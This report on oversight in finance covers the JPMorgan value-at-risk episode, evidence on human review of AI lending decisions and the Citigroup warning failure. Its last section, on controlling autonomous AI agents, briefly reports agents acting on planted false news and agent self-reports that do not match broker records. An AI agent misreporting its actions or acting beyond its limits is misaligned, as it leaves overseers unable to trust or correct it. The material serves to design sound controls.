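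One of those measurements was *value at risk*, here the daily loss that the portfolio was expected to exceed on only one day in twenty. In January 2012 the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. The bank temporarily raised the bank-wide limit. At the end of the month it switched the office to a new model, which cut the reported figure from $132 million to $66 million overnight, although the traders had not halved their positions. They added heavily to those positions over the next two months.

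The bank's later investigation found that part of the new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate went from 100 to 110, the correct result was 10/105, or about 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or about 4.8%. The error made the market look about half as volatile as it was. In May the bank went back to the old model and revised the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

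Other measurements had also shown warning signs. In a March 2013 report, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits from January to April 2012. Managers and risk staff routinely received notice of the breaches, but mostly ignored them or ended them by raising the limit. In early March 2012, another risk measure indicated a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year, but one of the office's own risk managers dismissed the figure as "garbage". It was very close to the eventual loss.

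In July, JPMorgan conceded in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that the Chief Investment Office's judgement, execution and escalation had been "poor", and that scrutiny had not kept up as the office's activities became more complex. The bank's investigators later concluded that the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, could have better tested what he was told.

Raising a limit can be justified. The business may have outgrown it, and hundreds of breaches in four months suggest that these limits no longer constrained anyone. But someone who does not benefit from the change should make the decision, and the breach should stay on the report until that person has explained the change in writing.

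A change of model needs similar care. Under SS1/23, firms should compare a model's output before and after a material change with what actually happened. The bank could also have shown its managers both models' results side by side for several months. A sudden fall from $132 million to $66 million without any asset sales would then have been a reason to examine the new model. The same precaution works when a vendor's update makes an AI tool's error rate fall overnight.

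### When good figures hide poor oversight

Even managers who respond to every alert can miss serious harm, because an average may barely move when a small group suffers badly. Suppose a fraud filter handles a million honest payments a month and blocks 0.4% of them, which is below its amber threshold of 0.6%. After an update, the filter starts blocking 6% of the 20,000 payments made by customers who have recently moved to the country. That is fifteen times the previous rate, but the overall rate rises only to 0.51%, so nobody gets an alert.

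The bank could set a separate threshold for this group if it had thought of the group beforehand. It cannot do this for every group, because more groups mean more false alarms. Sampled case reviews help find the groups that nobody thought of. About 23% of the wrongly blocked payments now come from recent arrivals, so an employee who reads 50 of them would find about 12 from this group and probably notice the pattern.

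Targets cause a different problem, because a number becomes a worse guide to what people are doing once they have a reason to hit it. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. If managers judge an alert team by how many alerts it closes within a day, the team can meet the target by marking difficult ones "no fault found", and the report will then show a faster team and fewer faults.

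The remedy is independent testing by people whose pay does not depend on the result. Internal auditors could pick 20 closed alerts each quarter and reinvestigate them from the original data. If they find real faults in five, the bank knows it cannot rely on its closing times as evidence. They could also measure something that is not one of the team's targets, such as how often the same fault returns within three months.

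Some reports fail because nobody reads them. A manager who receives every month 60 pages of tables marked green will eventually stop opening them, and will miss a warning on page 41. Shorter reports and named recipients help, but the bank should also test whether alerts lead to action.

A bank can test its response to an alert by rehearsing a shutdown. On a quiet morning, risk staff send a test alert at 10:00 and record what happens. Perhaps the owner is on holiday, the deputy reads the alert at 10:25 but has no login for the control panel, and the team switches to the fallback model at 11:40. If the alert had been real, the faulty model would have decided about 80 loan applications in those 100 minutes. A faulty payment system could have done far more damage. The bank learns from the drill that the deputy needs a login, which a monthly report would not have revealed.

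The rehearsal should include running on the fallback for an hour or two to find out whether it works and whether staff can keep up. Knight's 2011 loss began with test data left over from a drill, so the rehearsal is not over until someone has confirmed that every desk is back on live data.

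## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Several regulators require or expect people to review an AI tool's decisions. Reviewers can reverse right decisions as well as correct wrong ones, though managers tend to assume that review can only help. A bank can find out in one morning whether its staff know how to switch a tool off, but learning whether reviewers improve the tool's decisions takes much longer.

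Suppose a tool makes 1,000 lending decisions and gets 40 of them wrong. A loan officer reviews them all and corrects 20 of the 40, but also reverses 29 of the 960 right decisions, which is only 3%. The lender ends up with 49 wrong decisions, 20 from the tool and 29 from the officer, which is nine more than it would have had without the review.

### What must hold for review to help

Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *r* the share of its right decisions that the reviewer reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if

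*c* × *e* > *r* × (1 − *e*).

In the example, the left side is 2% and the right side is 2.9%. The officer would have to reverse fewer than 20 right decisions to reduce the total number of errors. So more than half of the officer's overrides must be correct, and here only 20 of 49 are.

Improving on the tool's decisions gets harder as the tool gets more accurate. If the tool made only 10 errors in 1,000 decisions and the officer still caught half of them, the officer would have to reverse no more than four of the 990 correct decisions to reduce the total number of errors. An officer who reduced errors before an upgrade may therefore add to them afterwards, even if they review decisions in the same way.

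Some errors also cost more than others. In the earlier loan example, a default cost the lender £5,000 and a repaid loan earned it £400. If the 20 corrected decisions all stopped loans that would have defaulted, and the 29 reversed ones all stopped loans that would have been repaid, the review saves £100,000 and gives up £11,600. The lender gains £88,400 overall, but 29 people who would have repaid don't get their loans. A manager needs to see the two kinds of error separately to judge whether that is acceptable.

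Lenders can also limit review to doubtful cases. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applications are close to the cut-off, and 30 of the 40 errors are among them. An officer with the same habits corrects 15 of those errors and reverses about five of the 170 right decisions, which leaves 30 errors across all 1,000 applications. This is the best result so far, but it assumes that officers judge doubtful cases as well as they judge easy ones.

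### Experiments with real loans

The assumption that human reviewers catch the errors may not hold in car lending. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on the riskier and more complex loans that a lender would normally send to them. They did particularly badly where their own interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. However, the experiment compared people with the algorithm, so it doesn't show how much they could have improved its decisions.

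Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, tested that directly. They worked with Credit2B, a company that rates business customers for suppliers that sell to them on credit. Costello sits on its advisory board. All 428 suppliers in the experiment saw a credit limit that the company recommended for each customer, based on the output of a neural network. A random half also got a slider to raise or lower the limit, and were told to use their "expertise and private information".

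The suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations than those without it. The 2019 working paper *Machine + Man* reports that, over the next two months, the share of their customers' payments that became overdue also fell 13% more. The paper calls these late payments defaults, though some were only a few days late. The suppliers without the slider could also depart from the recommendations, so the experiment compares more human discretion with less and can't show how the model would have done alone.

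The improvement came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. For listed companies and for private companies that were active online, the suppliers' judgement added no measurable improvement. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider did worse on credit risk, although their sales orders grew. They may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. That can be sensible for a sales department, but it isn't what a risk committee wants from human review.

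Weaker but more recent evidence from a Chinese lender points the same way. *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation about the research, describes how this lender to small businesses in Zhejiang used only human judgement from 2016 to 2020 and let AI decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It then brought back loan officers, who made decisions with the AI's recommendation in front of them. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that the officers added more profit when a decision drew on more "soft" information, which is hard to enter in a database, such as an impression of how the owner runs the shop. They added less when their own incentives interfered. The data come from the lender's ordinary business, so other differences between the loans could explain part of the result.

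Both studies suggest that a reviewer helps by bringing information the model does not have. An officer who sees only the model's inputs is mostly guessing whether it has combined them correctly.

### Do reviewers stop a biased tool?

A reviewer who knows the customers may still not make lending fairer. The largest test with professionals comes from the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) studied how banking and recruitment staff oversee AI recommendations. They report the study in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* and give the details in a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

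The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany. Each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to lend to or hire. One group decided without AI, another had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. They told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

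The warning made no measurable difference, because participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias.

Participants also often overruled the AI. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI, but they overruled it so often that they earned no more than the group without one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence of independent judgement, since these participants rejected a lot of good advice and their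 decisions still reflected the AI's bias.

The lending part of the experiment was artificial. A "loan" was worth about €4.30, the money automatically tripled, and borrowers chose how much to send back. Real underwriters can check credit histories and hear customers' complaints. But most participants were experienced, and more than half often used decision-support software at work. Loan officers probably would not have noticed the alleged unfairness of Earnest's model when nobody had warned them about it.

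### Can explanations help people find mistakes?

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, an FCA research note, tested whether reviewers do better when the software explains its decisions. The 8,860 British adults who took part judged five invented credit decisions, earned money for right answers and knew that the algorithm could make mistakes. Two of the decisions were right, one used wrong data about a debt-collection account, and two came from poor logic. In one of these last two, the algorithm looked only at debt collections and so refused an applicant who earned £180,000 and used little of their available credit.

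Each participant saw one of four explanations. The table shows how many judged each faulty decision correctly.

| Explanation | Wrong data | Too much weight on one fact | Relevant facts ignored | All five decisions | Confident they could challenge a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data available to the algorithm | 92% | 77% | 51% | 82% | 72% |
| Facts it used, and their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% | 79% | 78% |
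| Both combined | 94% | 71% | 36% | 78% | 76% |
| Both, plus the exact decision rule | 92% | 59% | 31% | 75% | 76% |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked were more confident and less accurate, and those shown the exact rule did worst. Belton and colleagues suggest that the rule led people to check whether the algorithm had followed it rather than whether it made sense. The extra text may also have hidden the mistake. All four groups accepted the two right decisions about equally often, so the group with the least information wasn't simply more suspicious.

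These participants were members of the public. A trained underwriter would probably find it odd to refuse someone on £180,000 because of one old debt. But the task was easier than real review in that three of the five decisions were wrong. With a tool that errs on 4% of cases, a reviewer may see 25 decisions before reaching a wrong one.

The results support giving reviewers the original data first, so they can check what went into the decision. An explanation of the model's logic is more useful to a validator who has time to question it.

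### When the advice comes from a language model

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can produce: *errors of commission*, in which people follow wrong advice, and *errors of omission*, in which they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. A loan officer makes an error of commission by accepting an inflated income figure, and an error of omission by overlooking a forged payslip because the fraud filter raised no alert.

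Generative AI probably makes errors of commission more likely, because its wrong answers read as well as its right ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for half of the group, and those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial took place in the summer of 2025 with physicians in Pakistan, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It shows that 20 hours of training were not enough, but not that training is useless, because everyone in the trial had taken the course.

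Banks cannot count on customers to catch a chatbot's mistakes either. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), ordinary people took investment advice from different versions of an AI adviser and trusted the worse one just as much as the better one.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, adds that a team may still do slightly better than people without AI. A bank that compares its officers' work before and after it introduces a tool may therefore see an improvement without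 learning that the tool would have done better alone.

Some newer results are more encouraging. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with answers from a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, worse than the model alone, while those who also saw a language model's explanations got 72.5% right. The group with explanations kept 89.2% of the model's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, the best result of any group.

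The same reviewers would make a good credit model's decisions much less accurate. At those rates, they would correct 19 of the 40 errors in the 1,000 lending decisions but wrongly change about 104 of the 960 right ones, leaving the lender with about 125 errors instead of 40. People would probably interfere less with a more accurate tool, so this overstates the harm. But a bank can learn little about reviewing a model that is wrong 4% of the time from an experiment with one that is wrong 40% of the time.

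The benefit of written explanations also depends on the task. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and criminal reoffending with the help of an AI model. Adding a language model's analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or how much they relied on the AI.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings and one click

Many firms use warnings to get a person's attention at the right moment. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describe how a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm dismissed hundreds of warnings at once on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. Like Knight, the firm was using ordinary trading software.

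The trader wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the one for their value. That created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The trader then checked a field that normally displayed the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected to see.

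At 08:56 a box opened with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Reading them all at five seconds each would have taken about an hour. The trader overrode every warning that wasn't an absolute block with a single click. The warning about the basket's total value would have been the most useful, but because of the missing data it showed only that the value could not be found. A final box correctly showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

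Other employees could have stopped the sale. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another monitoring team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and that team raised the matter by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. The trader found the mistake after noticing an unexpected position in a separate risk system. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares and European share prices had briefly dropped. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it about £62 million.

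A shorter list of warnings would have helped. But the final box was short and accurate, and it showed a figure more than 3,000 times the intended sale. Someone who has just clicked past 711 warnings is unlikely to read one more carefully.

The blocks that nobody could override worked much better. They made up 65 of the 711 warnings and stopped $248 billion of orders whether or not the trader read them. Citigroup's New York desk had used a block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but its London desk didn't have one. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled the whole order.

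It takes no judgement to see that a $444 billion sale is a mistake, so a bank should not depend on a person to catch it. Software can enforce a limit on the size of a sale, which leaves reviewers with fewer warnings and more time for cases where the right answer is uncertain.

### Does a duty of human oversight excuse bad tools?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green draws on evidence of this kind to argue that people cannot do what many oversight rules require. He says the rules still make an agency's use of an algorithm look responsible, because somebody is supposedly checking it. He concludes that they "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" without fixing the tools' basic problems (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić).

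A lender could use human review in the same way. If critics call its scoring model unfair, the lender can reply that a loan officer makes the final decision. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that this reply is weak, because professionals followed a discriminatory AI even after a warning.

Green would replace this with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review both.

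*Better together* (Corrêa, 2025), a study of the EU's AI Act, sets out the arguments for human oversight, namely that it can reduce bias and error and that it makes a person accountable for the result. But accountability can fall on the wrong person. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite research on the "moral crumple zone", in which a person near the machine absorbs the blame for its failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A loan officer who has 72 seconds for each refusal is in that position, and can take the blame instead of the manager who set the quota.

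Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight easily fails, but say firms have to design it better, with developers and compliance staff supporting the loan officer. An officer who sees 50 applications a day is unlikely to notice that a model refuses one group slightly too often, but a developer with 50,000 results can measure it. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a reviewer present is not enough.

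Anyone who makes this reply concedes much of Green's case, because the developers and compliance staff do roughly what he means by institutional oversight. His claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad for lending, where Costello and colleagues found that suppliers improved on a model for customers on whom it had little information. His demand for evidence before a tool goes into use is harder to answer. A bank would not launch a credit model without testing it, and it has no good reason not to test the reviewers on whom the model's safety supposedly depends.

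### What makes review better

The evidence is strongest for giving reviewers information the tool lacks, and it comes from both the suppliers' slider and the Zhejiang lender. A bank can let officers phone an applicant, visit a business or ask for another document. It can also send them cases where the model has little data, such as a new company with no accounts, as well as those with middling scores.

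Officers also need the authority to refuse a recommendation, and to know that their managers want them to use that authority. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. But authority can backfire if officers earn a commission on each loan. Both the car-lending experiment and the Zhejiang study found that human judgement was less valuable where incentives conflicted.

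The evidence on time is more indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Many lending systems probably also make corrections harder than they should be. If an officer can accept a recommendation with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the software discourages corrections. Accepting and rejecting should take about the same effort.

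A bank can also ask reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer, which researchers call *cognitive forcing*. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance. Deciding first also takes much of the time the tool was meant to save. An officer who needs ten minutes to assess an application from scratch can do 48 in an eight-hour day, compared with 240 at two minutes each. Deciding first makes sense for large loans and a random sample of the rest. For routine cases, it is more practical to make checking easy, for instance by showing the payslip beside the income figure the AI took from it.

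Planting errors is a good way to measure how well reviewers catch them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians judged six cases, and the AI's recommendations in three of them contained deliberate errors. A bank could slip altered old applications into an officer's queue and make sure that no decision on them reaches a customer. If the officer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between about 46% and 74%. The bank also needs to include some applications that the tool decided correctly, to measure how many right decisions the officer reverses. There seems to be no published trial in lending that tests whether planted errors make reviewers more alert.

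Giving reviewers feedback on their decisions has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) sensibly recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, but the experiment did not test this. Repayment results come too late to teach a loan officer much. A second underwriter who reassesses a sample of overrides without seeing the first decision can give the officer an opinion within a week, though both may miss the same things.

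A large lender can run its own version of the slider experiment. It could randomly send half of its doubtful applications to an officer and let the model decide the rest, then compare the two halves' approval rates and the default rates on their approved loans. It would need about 5,300 loans in each half to reliably detect a fall in the default rate from 4% to 3%. A small lender doesn't have that many doubtful cases, and would have to pool its results with other lenders or rely on planted errors.

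## How does oversight change when AI agents act on their own?

A loan officer who reviews a credit model's recommendation has one decision to check, and the lender pays out nothing until the officer approves the loan. An AI agent may make dozens of decisions on the same file. It chooses which records to open, which other tools to run and when the work is finished, and it may send the money before anyone reviews those choices.

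### What is new about an agent

Vendors use the word "agentic" loosely, sometimes for old workflow software that follows fixed rules. The FCA's Mills Review reserves it for systems that plan their own work, choose their own tools and judge when to involve a person. The Review also distinguishes autonomy from automation. A lender moves along the Review's spectrum from operator to observer when it hands over work that a person used to direct. If it already approves loans automatically and replaces its old formula with an AI model, it hardly moves, because nobody's job changes.

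The Review's examples from financial crime show how much an analyst's job can change. As an operator, the analyst asks the AI to summarise a customer's file. Later the analyst and the AI build a case together, and then the AI sorts the alerts and proposes which ones to pursue. As an approver, the analyst receives a finished investigation with a draft report to the authorities and decides whether to file the report. As an observer, the analyst watches for drift while the AI runs investigations and adapts its own detection methods.

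An agent with memory can act on false information days after storing it, a problem that a credit-scoring model doesn't have. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with an invented trade in shares of the chipmaker NVIDIA. On day 1, a trading agent receives an altered headline about an upgrade and stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. The agent buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5, and a loss on day 9 starts a review. A reviewer who checked only the day 5 order would find a sensible purchase based on a belief the agent already held. The reviewer has to trace that belief back to the headline to find the fault, then look for every other decision that relied on it.

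### How errors build up

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and errors in different steps are unrelated. It completes a 10-step task correctly about 90% of the time. For 50 steps, the chance is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605,

or about 60%. To get 99% of its 50-step tasks right, the agent would have to get each step right 99.98% of the time.

Errors are rarely independent in practice, and an agent can complete more tasks than this formula suggests. Suppose nine tasks in ten are easy and the agent gets 99.9% of their steps right, but it gets only 90.9% right on the remaining hard tasks. It still averages 99% per step, but completes about 86% of all tasks because its errors are concentrated in the hard ones, nearly all of which fail. If managers can recognise the hard tasks in advance and give them to employees, the agent will complete about 95% of the rest.

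Automatic checks during the task also help. If ordinary software catches and corrects 80% of errors as they happen, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and about 90% of 50-step tasks succeed. Such software can easily detect a refund larger than the original payment, but it is much less likely to detect that the agent has misunderstood the customer's complaint.

Agents are improving quickly, but the usual measure of their progress is easy to misread. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the longest software task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need to do it. The Mills Review cites METR's figures of about four minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. By November 2026, METR had measured up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

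These are the lengths at which a model succeeds half the time, which would be a terrible rate for payments. If the chance of failure is the same in every minute of work, the task length at which the same model succeeds 99% of the time is

27 hours × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) ≈ 23 minutes.

Banking tasks differ from software tasks, so this figure is a poor basis for policy. But it shows why an agent that can work for a day may still need checking every half hour.

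### Why people cannot approve everything

If a bank's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person spends two minutes approving each one, the approvals take 333 hours, which would occupy about 42 full-time reviewers working without breaks. Each reviewer would handle 240 actions a day. If 1% of the actions are wrong, each would see two or three bad ones a day, which makes automation bias hard to resist.

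Reviewers who approve actions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from the sequence. An agent might look up a customer, change the phone number on the account and send a security code to the new number. Each action is routine, but together they could give a fraudster control of the account. A reviewer who sees only the last action has little reason to refuse it.

The Mills Review expects firms to choose between approving an action beforehand, supervising the work as it happens and reviewing exceptions, depending on the risk and whether they can reverse the action. It warns that having a person "in the loop" will not be enough. The firm has to decide what that person should do, what information they receive, when they can intervene and how they record an objection.

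### An agent for disputed payments

Disputed payments are a good test because the work is repetitive and mistakes hurt people. In a dispute, a customer tells the bank that they didn't make a card payment or that the goods never arrived. The Mills Review lists disputed transactions among the work more likely to need human approval, review or escalation.

Suppose a bank receives 2,000 disputes a day and its agent takes five actions on each. It reads the claim, finds the payment, compares it with the customer's usual spending, decides, and then issues a refund or a refusal. That makes 10,000 actions, so approving them all would require the 42 reviewers. The bank could instead divide the disputes like this, and give reviewers ten minutes for each case they read:

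| Type of dispute | Number a day | Who decides | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund of up to £500 | 1,440 | The agent; a person checks 100 afterwards | 17 hours |
| Refund above £500 | 160 | A person | 27 hours |
| Refusal of any size | 300 | A person | 50 hours |
| Unusual case | 100 | A person | 17 hours |
| Total | 2,000 | | About 110 hours |

The bank now needs 14 reviewers instead of 42, and each has time to read the customer's own evidence. Refusals go to a person even though they cost the bank nothing, because a customer who wrongly loses £400 may miss a rent payment, and reversing the refusal a month later wouldn't undo that.

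Having staff approve the small refunds would cost more than it saved. If the refunds average £60 and the agent gets 2% wrong, the bank wrongly pays out about £1,700 a day. Reading all of the day's 1,440 refunds would take 240 hours, which costs £6,000 at £25 an hour, and the reviewers would still miss some of the errors.

A size threshold can miss related claims that each fall below it. A customer who disputes twelve payments of £80 is claiming £960, so the £500 limit should apply to the customer's total. Ordinary software outside the agent should calculate that total, because an agent that has misread a claim may also group it incorrectly.

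**Spending limits** cap the loss when the agent goes wrong in a way nobody expected. The £500 limit on each refund isn't enough by itself, since 1,440 refunds of £500 would come to £720,000. The usual total is about £86,000 a day, so the bank might also set a daily limit of £120,000. But if an airline collapses and thousands of passengers each claim £300, about 400 valid claims would use up the daily limit. Somebody needs the authority to raise it that morning, after confirming that the airline has collapsed.

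**Access limits** restrict what the agent can do. This agent needs to read payments and issue refunds, but not to change a customer's address or add a new payee. The bank can also make the refund system send money only to the card or account that made the original payment, so that a mistaken refund at least goes to a customer it knows. Nagaraj and Lee give a theoretical reason to prefer such limits where an action could be catastrophic. In their model of an arms race between attackers and defenders, removing a dangerous ability works however capable the attacker becomes, while detection loses its value unless the defender keeps improving it. Access limits also make the agent less useful. For example, it cannot help a customer whose old account has closed and must pass the case to an employee.

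Reviewing exceptions depends on recognising them. The agent could refer cases when it is unsure, but Ren and colleagues report that trading agents' stated confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. An agent may therefore never refer the cases it misunderstands most badly. Fixed rules also help, such as sending a person every dispute that mentions a bereavement or involves a customer's third claim in a month, but they catch only the kinds of trouble that somebody anticipated.

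Sampling can find the other kinds, but slowly. With 100 checks a day and a 2% error rate, reviewers find about two wrong refunds a day, enough to track the agent's general performance. But if a new fault affects only three of the 1,440 daily refunds, the sample has about a 19% chance of including one on any given day. The bank would then take five days on average to find the first case, and by then 15 customers would have had the wrong result. The money would also have left the bank, so sampling should not be the main control over irreversible actions.

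A complete record lets the bank work out afterwards what happened. For each dispute, it should include the customer's original message, the data the agent retrieved and when, the model version, every action in other systems, and any approval by a person. It should also include the agent's explanation of its decision, which the bank should treat as a claim to check. In the NVIDIA example, the agent's books show 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend that no stage of an agent's work should pass review based only on what the agent reports. Records alone don't prevent problems, and they contain a lot of private information that the bank must protect.

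**Automatic stops** are the only one of these controls likely to be fast enough to contain a runaway fault. The agent normally issues about one small refund a minute. If a fault makes it issue 20 a second, it will reach the daily limit of £120,000 in 100 seconds, before most people could find the right screen. A rule that halts the agent after 30 refunds in a minute would stop it in a second and a half, after it had paid out about £1,800. The rule might also halt the agent wrongly on a busy Monday. A stop can leave work half done, such as a cancelled card with no replacement on order, so someone needs a list of unfinished cases and the job of completing them.

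### What firms have deployed

Few banks seem ready to give an agent even this much freedom. In the latest British survey, fewer than one in ten firms used agents to make payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within a year. The Mills Review reports that more than half of the respondents to an industry survey were piloting or deploying agents, mostly for limited purposes and under human oversight. Software development has gone further, and some developers now let an agent write and test code while they act only as consultants or approvers.

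Most agents still need close supervision and handle only a few steps, according to a Financial Institutions News summary of a paper by Britain's four digital regulators. In December 2025, The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that NatWest was testing agents that investigate and analyse complaints, Lloyds was running a pilot for its employees, and JPMorgan was using agents in the back office. Lim (2026) reports in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* that the Singaporean bank DBS was trying out agents for complex work in several offices by May 2026.

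These accounts describe what the agents are for but give no error rates, so a board can't use a competitor's announcement to judge whether a complaints agent is reliable enough.

### What tests of finance agents have found

The published tests mostly concern trading, where success is easy to measure. Ren and colleagues, who reviewed them in November 2026, describe a basic problem with testing an agent on past data: the underlying language model's training data may include what happened next. In one study, a model given company earnings calls from 2019 listed COVID-19 as a risk. Instructing it to ignore later knowledge did not help.

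This can make an agent look far better than it is. *Profit Mirage*, a study which the survey summarises, compared trading agents' results before and after the end of their models' training data. Their Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, fell by 51 to 62% afterwards. Vendors' stated cutoff dates are not a safe guide. Another study found that 2026 models' knowledge actually ended three to six months earlier.

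Some of the apparent skill is real. Researchers trained a model only on text published before each test period, so it had no information about later events. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. On those figures, at least 54 to 62% of the predictive power was genuine. A firm could therefore have a useful trading agent but greatly overestimate its usefulness.

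Agents also act on false information. In a test with fabricated financial news, 69% of the false items reached the agent's decision and about 27% changed the trade. A dispute agent faces a similar risk because it reads messages and documents from people who want a refund.

When something goes wrong, finding the cause is difficult even with logs. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed tasks that several agents had worked on together. The best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time, but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. These were not financial tasks, and the methods will probably improve. For now, a bank that plans to investigate failures afterwards should check that it can, perhaps by giving an auditor ten old cases and asking at which step each went wrong.

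No study in the survey recorded everything a reviewer would need to reconstruct a decision. Researchers usually kept the agent's reasoning, but less often recorded who had approved an order or whether the agent would make the same decision again. Trading results are also a poor guide to how an agent would treat a customer who disputes a £90 payment, so a bank has to test that itself.

### How much freedom should agents have?

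The FCA published its expectations for AI agents on 24 November 2026. A regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible for an agent, whether the firm built or bought it. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms must be able to show they understand how much autonomy their systems have, the risks this creates, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. For the dispute agent, the responsible manager should be able to explain the £500 limit and what happens on the day an airline fails.

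The FCA also addresses agents that belong to customers. It asks firms to consider whether to accept a payment ordered by an agent, and what liability they would take on. Technology companies may need the FCA's permission once their agents start to move money or arrange borrowing. Stan (2026) notes in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that calling themselves technology providers will not exempt them.

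AI agents that act for customers will make disputes harder to settle. If an agent buys a flight on the wrong date, the customer authorised the agent but never wanted that flight. According to A&O Shearman, the Mills Review predicts that firms unable to tell who would bear such a loss will ask the customer to confirm each step. This would protect the firm, but it would also remove most of the reason for using an agent.

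AsiaOne's *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* (2026) describes a "know your agent" protocol that Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, is developing. It would let a bank find out whom an agent represents, what authority it has and how reliable it is. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advises customers not to give agents their login details until something like this exists. Chia says that, in general, controls should become stronger as an agent gains more discretion and its actions have more impact.

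In July 2026, MAS and a group of companies published a framework for firms' own agents called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. Under the framework, software checks each action against the agent's authority and the firm's limits before the action takes effect, and keeps a record. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) explains that software does the checking because agents act too fast for people to intervene in practice. The framework is not regulatory guidance, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out, and it does not indicate what MAS may expect of firms later. In the United States, SR 26-2 does not cover agents.

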